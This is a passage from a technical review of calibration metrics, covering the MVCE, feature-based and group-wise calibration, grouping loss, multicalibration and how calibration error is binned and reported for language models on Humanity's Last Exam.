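Huang and colleagues also tested the MVCE on simulated data, following Roelofs and colleagues. They drew scores from a Beta(0.2, 0.7) distribution, in which most scores are close to 0 and some are close to 1, and set the true frequency at each score c to c². They compared three estimates with the true calibration error on 200 simulated datasets at each sample size. The MVCE came closest, followed by the sweep and the equal-count ECE with 32 bins, in that order.

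In this simulation, however, the model overpredicts at every score, since c² is smaller than c between 0 and 1. Errors therefore can't cancel within a bin, and even a single bin would give the exact ECE. The test can't show whether random bins would find an error that changes sign.

The stated true error also seems to be wrong. The averages of c and c² follow from the standard formulas for the Beta distribution:

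mean score = 0.2/0.9 = 0.2222

mean true frequency = (0.2 · 1.2)/(0.9 · 1.9) = 0.1404.

The difference, 0.082, is both the size of the overall bias and the exact ECE. But Huang and colleagues say that they used the root of the squared version, which is

√( (0.2 · 1.2 · 0.7 · 1.7)/(0.9 · 1.9 · 2.9 · 3.9) ) = 0.1215.

They state a true error of 0.0868, which matches neither value. This discrepancy reverses the ranking of the two measures. In large samples, the MVCE approaches 0.082 and the root of the squared ECE approaches about 0.12. Measured against 0.0868, the MVCE is off by only 0.005 and the ECE by about 0.035. Measured against 0.1215, the ECE is almost exact and the MVCE is off by 0.04.

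Huang and colleagues observed that the MVCE did best with a moderate number of bins. The same calculation may explain why. With large bins the MVCE is 0.082, and noise raises it as the bins shrink. It passes the stated value of 0.0868 at roughly 17 cases per bin and keeps rising, so some intermediate number of bins will match that value whatever the model's errors look like.

Their appendix repeats the test with two other combinations of scores and frequencies. The table gives the absolute value of the overall bias and the square root of the squared version for all three combinations, calculated from the same formulas.

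| Distribution of scores | True frequency at score c | Overall bias | Root of the squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.2, 0.7) | c² | 0.082 | 0.122 |
| Beta(0.4, 0.7) | c² | 0.121 | 0.151 |
| Beta(0.6, 0.7) | c³ | 0.209 | 0.247 |

The model overpredicts at every score in these cases too, so they have the same limitation. A fairer test would use a frequency curve that crosses the diagonal. The model with scores of 0.1 and 0.9 is a simple example. Its true error is 0.20 and its MVCE is 0.013.

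### Later use in advertising

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Multi-Field Model Calibration*, adopted the MVCE as one of their measures of global error. They worked at Huawei and Tsinghua University, also on advertising, and kept shuffling until the running average settled. Their results on the Avazu data are much what one would expect from a measure of overall bias:

| Method | Sorted ECE | MVCE |
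|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0123 | 0.0117 |
| All scores multiplied by one constant | 0.0056 | 0.0038 |
| Histogram binning | 0.0149 | 0.0038 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 0.0037 | 0.0015 |

Multiplying every score by the same constant, about the crudest correction possible, lowered the MVCE exactly as much as histogram binning did. Yet histogram binning made the sorted ECE worse. The remaining MVCE of 0.0038 can't be mostly noise, since another method reached 0.0015 on the same test cases. It is more likely an overall bias that appeared because the click rate changed between the recalibration day and the test days.

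On Huawei's own data, which record whether a click led to a conversion such as a purchase, seven recalibration methods that ignore features raised the MVCE from 0.0008 to 0.0015 or 0.0016, while six of them lowered the sorted ECE. A simpler explanation than worse calibration overall is that the original model happened to have the right average for the test days, and recalibration moved the average away while improving calibration within score ranges. Using the MVCE alone would lead a reader to conclude that recalibration had nearly doubled the error.

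Zhao and colleagues warn that errors can cancel, leaving a small overall bias when scores are too high for one advertiser and too low for another. They report the error for each value of a field, such as the advertiser or the website, alongside the MVCE.

Other work on advertising uses simpler global measures. *MCNet* (2025) reports the ratio of predicted to actual clicks together with a field-level error. The ratio measures overall bias directly but clearly does not measure bias within particular groups. *Deep Ensemble Shape Calibration* (2024) omits both that ratio and the ordinary ECE from its main results because every method it compares does well on them. It reports errors within fields instead.

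### Partitions that can reveal a local error

The general definition of the MVCE doesn't require shuffling, and the measure is much more useful when the partitions keep similar errors together. For the model with scores of 0.1 and 0.9, dividing the cases at a random threshold between 0 and 1 separates the two scores 80 per cent of the time and gives a binned ECE of 0.20. Otherwise, all the cases fall in one bin and the binned ECE is zero. The average is 0.16, compared with 0.013 for shuffled bins. These partitions are also random, but they depend on the scores. The averaged two-bin error of Hartline and colleagues uses partitions of this kind.

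Adding one good partition to many uninformative ones has little effect on the MVCE. If one of 100 partitions is sorted and gives 0.20, and the other 99 are shuffled and give 0.013, the MVCE is only 0.015 with p = 1 and 0.024 with p = 2. A high power p would bring the MVCE closer to the largest single value, but Huang and colleagues don't propose a special role for high p.

Taking the largest value has some theoretical justification. With enough data, any partition fixed in advance gives a lower limit on the true error, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues also note, so the largest of several such limits is closest to the true error. In the 10,000-case example, the largest of the population errors with ten, 20 and 100 equal-count bins equals the exact ECE, while their average is about half of it. In a real sample, though, a calibrated model would show an error of about 0.036 by chance with 100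 bins, and the finest partition would nearly always give the largest value. An analyst would have to subtract the error expected by chance from each partition's value before comparing them.

Partitioning the inputs can reveal errors that no division of the scores will separate. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) measures error over 100 regression trees with random splits, each three levels deep. Each tree sorts cases by their inputs into at most eight groups, so the cases in a group have more in common than chance. The measurement trees deliberately cover a wider range of groups than the training trees, so a low error is harder to get merely by fitting the training groups.

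*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) shows how much the grouping can matter. In some of its tests, the researchers planted local errors that offset each other, so the overall error was near zero. A comparison over all the cases detected miscalibration in at most 0.7% of the runs. An audit within local groups, learned from the outcomes, located the faulty regions with an F1 score between 0.45 and 0.62, where 1 would mean finding every affected case and no others. But when the errors followed a feature unrelated to the outcome, groups based on a model of the errors scored higher (0.17 against 0.07 in one test and 0.75 against 0.43 in another).

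## Miscalibration in groups that share the same scores

Grouping cases by their features can reveal errors that no grouping by score will show, even with unlimited data. Suppose a model gives 10,000 people a 30% risk of some disease. Half belong to group A, where the true risk is 20%, and half to group B, where it is 40%.

| Group | People | Score | Cases implied by the scores | Actual cases | Difference |
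|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 0.30 | 1,500 | 1,000 | −500 |
| B | 5,000 | 0.30 | 1,500 | 2,000 | +500 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 0.30 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

The model is calibrated, because 30% of the people with a score of 0.30 have the disease. But it is off by ten percentage points in each group. The same error can occur at every score the model gives, with the true frequency 0.10 below the score in group A and 0.10 above it in group B.

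### Why narrower bins don't help

Every score measure, with or without bins, is computed from a list of scores and outcomes. If we draw people at random from this population, each has a score of 0.30 and a 30% chance of having the disease. A population in which everyone has a 30% risk would produce lists with the same distribution, so the exact ECE, the cumulative measures, the kernel error and rankECE can't distinguish the two populations. The MVCE's shuffled bins don't reveal the difference either, because each bin holds about the same mix of A and B.

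The error still leads to bad decisions. Suppose a false alarm is a third as bad as a miss, so it is best to treat anyone whose risk exceeds 25%. Following the model's scores would mean treating everybody. Per 100 people in group A, this would cause 80 false alarms, which are as bad as about 27 misses, while treating nobody in that group would cause only 20 misses.

Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, argue that this makes a calibrated score hard to apply to one person. A calibrated score of 0.7 means that the event happens in 70% of all cases with that score, but the user usually doesn't know which other cases those are. The rate may differ among people with similar features, though most users probably take the score to be the rate for that group.

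### Sorting by age instead of score

The simplest check is to put a feature in the place of the score. Kelly and Smyth (2022), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, define the variable-based calibration error (VECE) for a variable V, such as age, as

VECE = E|P(Y = 1 | V) − E[Z | V]|,

where Z is the score, here the model's confidence in its answer, and Y is 1 if the answer is right. To estimate it, they sort the cases by age, cut them into ten equal-count bins, and average the gaps between mean confidence and accuracy.

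One example is a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease, tested on 15,000 patients. After Platt scaling, its ECE was 0.74% and its VECE for age was 2.04%. The network was underconfident by five points or more for younger patients and overconfident for older ones. With 1,500 patients in a bin and an accuracy of around 75%, chance alone would produce an error of up to about 0.9%. The ECE is therefore within the range expected of a calibrated model, but the VECE is more than twice the upper end of that range.

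The effect was much larger for a network that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. These are the results that Kelly and Smyth report for age:

| Recalibration | ECE | VECE for age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.67% | 20.67% |
| Platt scaling | 4.57% | 10.13% |
| Beta calibration | 1.65% | 9.59% |
| Separate correction by age range | 1.64% | 2.11% |

The two errors were equal at first because the network was overconfident at every score and every age. With no underconfidence to offset this, both errors equaled the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. Beta calibration, which fits a flexible curve to the scores, removed most of the ECE. But the network's accuracy varied with age and its confidence hardly did, so it remained overconfident for people between 35 and 65 and became underconfident for everyone else. At the worst age, the estimated gap was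 23 points.

Not every feature reveals such an error. After beta calibration, a language model that judged whether Yelp reviews were positive had an ECE of 1.73% and a VECE for review length of only 0.37%.

A low VECE can also be misleading, because sorting people only by a feature ignores their scores. Suppose that at every age, half the people have a score of 0.1 and a true event frequency of 0.3, and the other half have a score of 0.9 and a true frequency of 0.7. The mean score and the event rate are both 0.5 at every age, so the VECE is zero, although the model is off by 0.20 for everyone. Kelly and Smyth prove that, for a model with two classes, either the ECE or the VECE can be zero while the other is 0.25.

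### Using the score and the feature together

The solution is to compare cases that agree on both. Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, do this with a feature that any image model can supply, which is how unusual an image is. They take the average distance from an image to its ten nearest neighbours in a held-out dataset, measured in the network's internal representation, and convert it into a proximity D between 0 and 1. Images with many close neighbours have high proximity. Their error measure is

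PIECE = E|P(Y = 1 | Z, D) − Z|.

A model might have a confidence of 0.7 on every image but be right on 50% of unusual images and 90% of typical ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its exact ECE is 0 and its PIECE is 0.2. In the population, PIECE is never smaller than the exact ECE, for the same reason that splitting score bins can't lower the binned error.

Xiong and colleagues tested 504 pretrained ImageNet models, comparing the most typical fifth of the images with the most unusual fifth after matching them on confidence. Most models were less accurate on the unusual images. The difference was statistically significant for more than 80% of the models, and for 72% after a correction for the number of tests. These percentages may be somewhat too high because the test treats repeated images as independent. A fifth of the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set contains at most 10,000 images,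 but the matching procedure draws 20,000 from each fifth, so some images must appear more than once.

Overfitting is a plausible cause. In one analysis, accuracy on low-proximity images was 32 percentage points higher in the training set than in the validation set. For high-proximity images, the gap was 0.6 points.

Temperature scaling left much of this error in place. On Yahoo questions from ten topics, it reduced the ECE of the language model RoBERTa from 4.56% to 0.50%, but PIECE only from 4.73% to 2.22%. PIECE uses more and smaller cells than the ECE, so its sampling floor is higher, and part of the 2.22% is probably noise. But some of it must be real miscalibration, because a correction that also used proximity, fitted on other data, lowered PIECE to 1.34%.

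### Grouping loss

Each of these checks depends on choosing the right feature. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, instead try to measure how much the true probabilities vary among all cases with the same score. They start from the Brier score. Its refinement loss, the part that relabelling the scores can't remove, has two components:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss.

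The grouping loss is the average variance of the true probabilities at a given score. The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain if every score equaled the true probability. In the disease example, the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4 and the score is 0.3, so the grouping loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The total loss of 0.21 is the sum of a calibration loss of 0, a grouping loss of 0.01 and an irreducible loss of 0.20.

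Nobody can observe the true probabilities, but any division of the cases by features gives a lower limit on the grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues obtain one as follows:

1. Cut the scores into bins.
2. In each bin, use half of the cases to fit a decision tree that separates regions with different outcome frequencies.
3. Measure the frequencies in those regions on the other half, and calculate their variance around the frequency of the whole bin.
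4. Subtract the variance that comes from sampling noise and from differences in score within the bin.

The corrections in the last step are large. If every region has a true frequency of 0.30 and contains 30 cases, noise alone produces a variance of about 0.21/30 = 0.007, nearly as much as the grouping loss in the disease example. Binning also adds variance. Suppose a perfect model gives half the cases in a bin a score of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. Splitting the bin by features that separate the two halves will produce a variance of 0.01, although there is no grouping loss at either score. Wide bins can therefore hide calibration error while making grouping loss look larger than it is.

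Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most of the models had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects as paintings, toys, tattoos and so on. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated but still strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the rest. Recalibration had almost no effect on the grouping loss, as expected, since it changes all cases with the same score in the same way.

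On ordinary ImageNet images they found little or no grouping loss, which seems to conflict with the results of Xiong and colleagues. The two findings are compatible if the differences in accuracy are small. When one half of a bin is five percentage points more accurate than the other, the grouping loss is 0.025², or about 0.0006. Such a difference is easy to detect by comparing thousands of matched images, but it hardly shows in a squared measure. The estimate is also a lower limit, so a value near zero doesn't rule out grouping loss.

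### Language models on unfamiliar topics

Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the same method to topic classification. They fine-tuned a language model, BART, on questions from five of the ten Yahoo topics and used it to predict whether a question was about a given topic. They found no evidence of grouping loss on the five training topics. On the five new topics, they found grouping loss both before and after isotonic regression, so the recalibrated scores were still too high for some kinds of questions and too low for others.

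This matters for anyone who checks a language model on one mix of questions and uses it on another. If a model is right on 90% of the history questions and 50% of the law questions it answers with 0.7 confidence, it looks calibrated on an even mix because its average accuracy is 70%. With 80% law questions, its accuracy at the same confidence falls to 58%. Calibration can also differ between groups whose errors don't cancel out. In the earlier experiment on rare diseases, a language model was badly calibrated for all patients but worst for those with the rarest diseases.

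### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) turned calibration within groups into a formal requirement called multicalibration. A predictor is multicalibrated on a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated on every one of them. The groups may overlap, so the same person can belong to the groups of women, people over 65 and women over 65.

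Their definition allows an error of α, and it allows some cases to be left out, since no sample can settle the frequency at a score that hardly anyone has. For a group S, it requires that after removing at most a fraction α of the members,

|v − average true probability of the remaining members with score v| ≤ α, for every score v.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) requires calibration on the whole group, because a direct check would mean trying every possible set of members to remove. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give a version that avoids this search. It cuts the scores into intervals of width λ and skips any interval that contains less than a fraction αλ of the group. With α = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and a group of 5,000, it skips intervals with fewer than 25 people. There are ten intervals, so this leaves out at most 250 people, or 5% of the group.

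In each remaining interval, the mean error must be at most α, however small the interval's share of the population. A large error in a small interval therefore can't be diluted, as it can in an average over all cases. If the collection includes A and B, the model in the disease example fails for any α below 0.10.

To make a predictor multicalibrated, their algorithm finds a group and an interval where the mean score is wrong, shifts the scores there, and repeats. They prove that this need not reduce accuracy. The mean squared distance from the true probabilities rises by less than 6α, if at all, and it falls when the changes to the scores are large. In the disease example, changing the scores to 0.20 and 0.40 lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20.

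### The average group or the worst one

A yes/no definition of calibration doesn't specify how to report the size of the error. Weighting the average by group size again dilutes errors in small groups, and if groups overlap, it also counts some people more than once.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, report the calibration error of the worst group. They ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets (five tabular, two text and two image), each with 10 to 20 groups based on attributes such as race, sex and age. On the tabular data, the algorithms did not improve the worst-group error of simple neural networks. Models that were calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within the groups too, and Platt scaling or isotonic regression sometimes did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithms.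 The algorithms helped more with models that were initially poorly calibrated and with large image and language models.

This is more reassuring than Kelly and Smyth's census example, and the difference may lie in the models. Their network was close to 100% confident at every age before recalibration, so its scores contained very little information about where it would fail, and no curve fitted to those scores could add that information. When a network's confidence already follows its accuracy, knowing which group a case belongs to adds less information about where the network will fail.

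The worst-group error, like the maximum gap over bins, can easily come from noise in a small group. If a calibrated model gives 25 people a score of 0.30, their observed frequency will differ from 0.30 by about 0.07 on average.

### Scaling each group by its noise

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, keep the maximum but adjust each group for its noise. Their statistic has four steps:

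1. Calculate the range of cumulative differences, as defined earlier, using only the members of group k. Call it D_k.
2. Calculate σ_k, the standard deviation of the group's final cumulative difference if the group were calibrated.
3. Divide D_k by σ_k. A calibrated group averages about 1.6.
4. Take the largest ratio over all groups, including the whole population (k = 0), and multiply it by σ_0 to return to the scale of a calibration error:

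M = max D_k · σ_0 / σ_k.

If the groups have similar scores, σ_0/σ_k is roughly the square root of the group's share of the population. In the disease example, D_k is about 0.10 for both groups, and each group is half the population, so M is about 0.10 × √0.5 = 0.071. For the whole population, D_0 would be about 0.007, entirely from noise.

The statistic would also detect the 100 overconfident cases in the earlier 10,000-case example if someone had defined them as a group. Their range is 0.36 and σ_k is 0.022, so the ratio is about 16. M would be about 0.074, whereas the range for all the cases together was 0.0036.

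Guy and colleagues generate groups automatically. They choose a feature at random, split the cases at the median of its distinct values, and keep one side at random. They repeat this with other features until another split would leave fewer than ten members. They use every group formed along the way, up to 1,000 in total. They tested this on US census data, with a model that predicts whether a household has a tablet computer, and used a quarter of the households as the test set. The table gives the ratios before and after isotonic regression, calculated from their reported values.

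| Households | Everyone, before | Everyone, after | Worst group, before | Worst group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange County (10,680) | 4.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| California (134,094) | 18.2 | 1.3 | 18.2 | 6.1 |

After recalibration, both models looked perfectly calibrated for the whole population, but the worst group still had a large ratio. The adjustment for noise is necessary. Without it, the largest range in the California data rose from 0.41 before recalibration to 0.53 after, so the model seemed to get worse. The standard deviation implies that the group with the 0.53 range was equivalent to fewer than 20 equally weighted households.

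In California before recalibration, the worst "group" was the whole population. Guy and colleagues acknowledge this drawback: when the overall error is large, M mainly reflects that error and gives small groups little weight. A group with 1% of the population and an error of 0.30 contributes only about 0.03. They consider these priorities sensible, since most users fix the overall error first. But they are poorly suited to assessing fairness, because a large error matters to the people in a small group regardless of the rest of the population. Reporting D_k and its ratio separately for each group would suit that purpose better.

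### False alarms from many groups

Scaling by σ_k makes the groups comparable, but it does not correct for picking the largest of 1,000 ratios. For a calibrated group of reasonable size, the chance of a ratio above 4.5 is about 1 in 40,000. The chance that at least one of 1,000 such groups exceeds it is at most about 2.5%, and the largest ratio would typically be about 3.8 if the groups were independent. The 4.5 for Orange County is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, especially since some groups have only about ten members, too few for the approximation to be accurate. The group's definition is also some reason for doubt, because it combined language, the sex of the householders, whether the census had filled in a missing answer about a telephone, and two sets of survey weights. The 6.1 for California is far too large to explain by the choice of the largest ratio.

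The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of conditions used to define them. Twenty yes/no features define 40 groups with one condition and 87,440 with up to four. Splitting each group into ten score intervals gives 874,400 cells. If an analyst tests each cell at the 5% level, there will be around 44,000 false alarms even when the model is calibrated.

A stricter threshold prevents this but requires a fairly modest increase in the number of cases per cell. The next table shows how many cases a cell needs for an error of 0.10 at a score of 0.30 to reach the threshold on average, with the chance of any false alarm kept below 5%.

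| Cells tested | Threshold in standard errors | Cases needed in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 346 |
| 874,400 | 5.43 | 620 |

The larger problem is that each added condition shrinks the cells. If each condition halves the group, four conditions and ten score intervals leave 1/160 of the data in each cell, so getting 620 cases per cell takes about 100,000 cases in total.

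The theory of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues shows the same pattern for learning a multicalibrated predictor. The number of cases they need grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but halving the smallest group's share multiplies it by 2.8, and halving the permitted error α multiplies it by 45. Their general algorithm takes computing time proportional to the number of groups. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every general algorithm needs time that grows at least as fast as some power of that number.

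Outcomes may also be scarce or observed only indirectly. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) estimates multicalibration error from weak labels, which give only partial information about the true outcome. In a toy problem with a fixed set of groups and score bins, the estimation error still shrank in proportion to 1/√n.

### Named groups and learned groups

An analyst can keep the number of tests small by naming the groups in advance. Hansen and colleagues choose groups that practitioners are likely to consider sensitive, such as seniors or Black women. The results are easy to understand and act on, and can be compared between models because the groups don't depend on the scores. Hansen and colleagues also point out that nearly every imperfect predictor is miscalibrated on some group, such as the set of cases it gets wrong, so miscalibration on a group means little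 unless there is a reason to care about that group.

But checking calibration within a named group can miss the same kind of error as checking it across the whole population. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a lender that puts little effort into assessing a disadvantaged community and gives all its members the community's average probability of repaying. The scores are perfectly calibrated within the community, yet the lender turns down people who would almost certainly repay. If the data identify those people, checking a richer collection of groups would reveal the error, even if nobody had thought to name those people as a group.

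Images and text may have no obvious groups to name. The trees of Perez-Lebel and colleagues seemed to separate realistic pictures from other renditions, a distinction the labels did not include. Learned groups seem better for discovering an unknown fault, provided that one set of cases defines the groups and another measures the error, because a tree can always find regions where the outcomes it was fitted to differ from the scores. An analyst who finds a plausible group this way can then treat it as a named group and test it on new data without further correction for the search.

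### When every individual is a group

If we keep dividing the groups by features, each one eventually contains a single person, and we have the same problem as when dividing by score leaves one case per bin. Being calibrated for every individual would mean giving each person their true probability, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that a small sample can't provide enough information for that. As a compromise, they ask for calibration only on groups that are large enough to measure and simple enough to identify from the data.

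Torabian and Urner prove that a calibrated predictor equals the true probabilities if and only if it also ranks all cases correctly, with different scores for different probabilities. The disease model fails this condition because it gives groups A and B the same score. The true probability itself depends on the information available to the model. Suppose a blood test would divide group A equally into people with a 10% risk and people with a 30% risk. The correct score for everyone in the group is 0.20 without the test result, but 0.10 or 0.30 with it.

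## How calibration scores are computed for current models, and how to check one

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, gives each model a single calibration error for all its answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues introduced the benchmark for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Each model is prompted for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model, o3-mini, judges whether the answer is right. The calibration error is the square root of the squared version, often called the RMS calibration error.

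### How the exam bins confidence

Scale Labs' official *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gives the source of the calculation but not the bin size. It uses the code from *PixMix* (2021), a paper on training image classifiers, with the default settings. *PixMix* combines the RMS error from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) with "adaptive binning", another name for equal-count bins.

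Nguyen and O'Connor (2015) introduced adaptive binning in *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models*. The analyst chooses a target bin size β instead of a number of bins, then sorts the cases by score. The first β cases form the first bin, the next β the second, and so on. If the last bin has fewer than β cases, it is merged with the one before. With β = 50, 2,530 answers would give 49 bins of 50 and a last bin of 80. Each bin's squared gap is weighted by the bin's size, so the larger last bin counts for more. Nguyen and O'Connor used β = 5,000 in their experiments and described the fair choice of bin size as a major unsolved issue. They give no rule for tied scores.

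Sampling noise has little effect on errors as large as those on the leaderboard. The standard error of a bin's observed frequency is at most 0.5/√β, or 0.071 for bins of 50. The square of the noise adds to the square of the true error, so noise would raise a true error of 0.39 to at most 0.396 and one of 0.20 to at most 0.212.

### Checking a published error without the code

If every answer is included, no choice of bins can bring the calibration error below the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. A single bin gives an ECE equal to that difference, splitting the bin can't lower the ECE, and the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports all three figures for four models on HLE, so we can compare them.

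They also replaced each model's confidences with random ones, spread evenly from 0% to 100%. For a model with accuracy a, the RMS error should then be close to

√(1/12 + (a − 1/2)²).

The table gives everything in percentage points.

| Model | Mean confidence minus accuracy | Published error | Random confidences, published | Random confidences, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7 | 34 | 36 | 41 |
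| o4-mini | 58.9 | 57 | 39 | 43 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 80 | 42 | 47 |
| o1 | 85.0 | 83 | 45 | 51 |

For the last three models, the published error is about two to three points below the smallest possible value, too large a gap to come from rounding. The random baselines are four to six points too low, and chance would move them by only about half a point. Very coarse bins aren't the cause either, since o3's baseline would be 39 even with two bins.

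Han and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. Leaving some of the most confident answers out of the sum would lower both sets of figures in this way, but other differences in the calculation might too. The discrepancy makes no practical difference for o1, which is overconfident by about 85 points however it is measured. It matters more for o3, because the published error is only two points below the published random baseline. Han and colleagues conclude that o3 is not significantly better than random.

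### Lower errors from better answers

When *Nature* published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* in January 2026, most of the models tested on HLE had calibration errors above 70%. Errors on the leaderboard now range from 20% to 89%, and most of the lower errors belong to more accurate models.

Part of this improvement would have happened even if the models had learned nothing about their own reliability. A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, so its error falls as it answers more questions correctly. The next table compares five leaderboard entries from spring 2026 with that strategy and with random confidences.

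| Model | Accuracy | Published error | Random confidences | Always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46 | 51 | 29 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44 | 38 | 29 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 41 | 50 | 30 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 | 47 | 32 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 67 | 39 | 76 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview does little better than it would if it stated 100% confidence every time, and all five models do worse than they would with random confidences. The lowest error on the leaderboard, 20%, belongs to a model with 46.5% accuracy. That error is well below the random baseline of 29%, but it doesn't show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because a model with the same accuracy that stated 46.5% for every question would have no error.

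### When stated confidences tie

The classifiers in *PixMix* output probabilities with many decimals, so two predictions rarely have the same confidence. Language models that give a confidence as part of their answer tend to repeat a few round values, as GPT-5.2 did with 90, 95 and 100 in the MMLU experiment described earlier. Han and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems, and o1 and o3-mini tended to give 100% for every answer.

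Equal-count bins then make the result depend on row order, as in the earlier example of a hundred days with the same forecast. The o1 model got 96.4% of the problems right, so its RMS error should be 3.6%, but it could reach √0.036, or 19%, if the file listed all the wrong answers together. The published figure is 4%, so the row order seems not to have inflated it.

With several round values, the damage is harder to notice. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with three levels of confidence:

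- 20 answers at 0.70, of which 14 are right
- 60 answers at 0.90, of which 54 are right
- 20 answers at 1.00, of which 18 are right

The model is calibrated at 0.70 and 0.90 but overconfident by 0.10 at 1.00, where 20% of the answers fall, so the correct ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. With four equal-count bins, all three boundaries fall within the block of answers at 0.90, so the gaps between confidence and accuracy depend on how the file orders the tied answers.

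| Answers in the bin | Gap if wrong answers come first | Gap if right answers come first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 at 0.70 and 5 at 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 25 at 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 25 at 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 5 at 0.90 and 20 at 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Binned ECE | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Both orders give an ECE about five times too large. In the first, the model looks worst at low confidence, while in the second it looks badly overconfident at high confidence. Shuffling the tied answers lowers the ECE, but it still averages about 0.045.

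The simplest remedy is to put each distinct score in its own bin, which gives a calibration error of 0.02 in any row order. Scores that only a few answers share will need to be merged with neighbouring scores, using a rule set in advance. The Python library MAPIE also keeps tied answers together, because it places bin edges at score values rather than row positions.

Ties in confidence affect calibration scores less when a model is heavily overconfident at every value, as many are on HLE. If mean confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the ordinary ECE equals overall mean confidence minus overall accuracy, regardless of row order. The RMS error can still change with row order because it depends on how evenly the gaps between confidence and accuracy are spread across bins.

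### Bins in other evaluations and in software

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tests ways of recalibrating language models after training on human preferences. It uses 14 bins because it has 3,000 test cases, whose cube root is 14.4. Its two fine-tuning methods consistently lowered the ECE, across several versions of the measure and on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

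The same paper clearly shows cancellation that no number of bins would reveal. The researchers plotted calibration separately for each answer option of the multiple-choice questions, and the results deviated from the diagonal in different directions. When they merged the options into one plot, the biases offset each other and calibration looked good.

Many analysts probably use their software's default binning. An older version of TorchMetrics' *calibration error* defaults to 15 equal-width bins. PyHealth, a library for medical models, uses 20 and offers equal-count bins as an option. LM-Polygraph, a library for measuring the uncertainty of language models, also defaults to 20 (*Source code for lm_polygraph.ue_metrics.ece*).

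LM-Polygraph can also rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, which matters more than the difference between 15 and 20 bins. If a model's scores run from 0.6 to 0.9, a score of 0.75 becomes 0.5. Rescaling is reasonable for an uncertainty score that was never a probability, but for stated probabilities it means the calibration error is computed on the rescaled numbers instead of the model's original outputs.

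### When the choice of bins matters little

The wording of the prompt can change the calibration error far more than the choice of bins. On GSM8k, o3 was right 96.7% of the time, with a mean confidence of 84% and a calibration error of 24%. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3's error fell to 9%, although its accuracy barely changed and it still didn't explain its confidence. That 15-point drop is much larger than we would expect from changing the number of bins on a model that is mostly underconfident.

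The choice of bins also had little effect on the rankings in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*. The study mainly examines a fault in several standard recalibration methods. Adding the same constant to all of a network's raw outputs for a pixel doesn't change its probabilities, but it does change the corrected probabilities these methods return. Versions without this fault generally had better calibration.

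Changing the bins did not solve the problem in Lechuga López and colleagues' study of intensive-care patients either. They tested whether a model could refer its uncertain cases to a doctor and perform better on the rest. They measured this with a selective AUC, which summarizes the model's AUC across different proportions of cases kept.

| Version of MedFuse | ECE | Selective AUC |
|---|---|---|
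| Original | 2.08% | 0.705 |
| With temperature scaling | 1.97% | 0.705 |
| With more weight on rare conditions in training | 4.88% | 0.764 |

Someone choosing by ECE would pick temperature scaling, which did not improve referrals, and reject the version with the best referral performance. Lechuga López and colleagues report that this mismatch between calibration and referral performance persisted when they used other bins, equal-count bins or the Brier score. Their class-by-class calibration errors have the flaw described earlier, since they group patients by outcome, but the selective AUC does not depend on those errors. The selective AUC varies a lot between conditions, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so the averages are a poor guide to any one condition.

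*Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data with yes/no outcomes. A model that ignores the inputs and always predicts the share of positive cases had the best average rank on a measure related to the ECE. TabICL, a neural network for tabular data, ranked first on log loss, which needs no bins.

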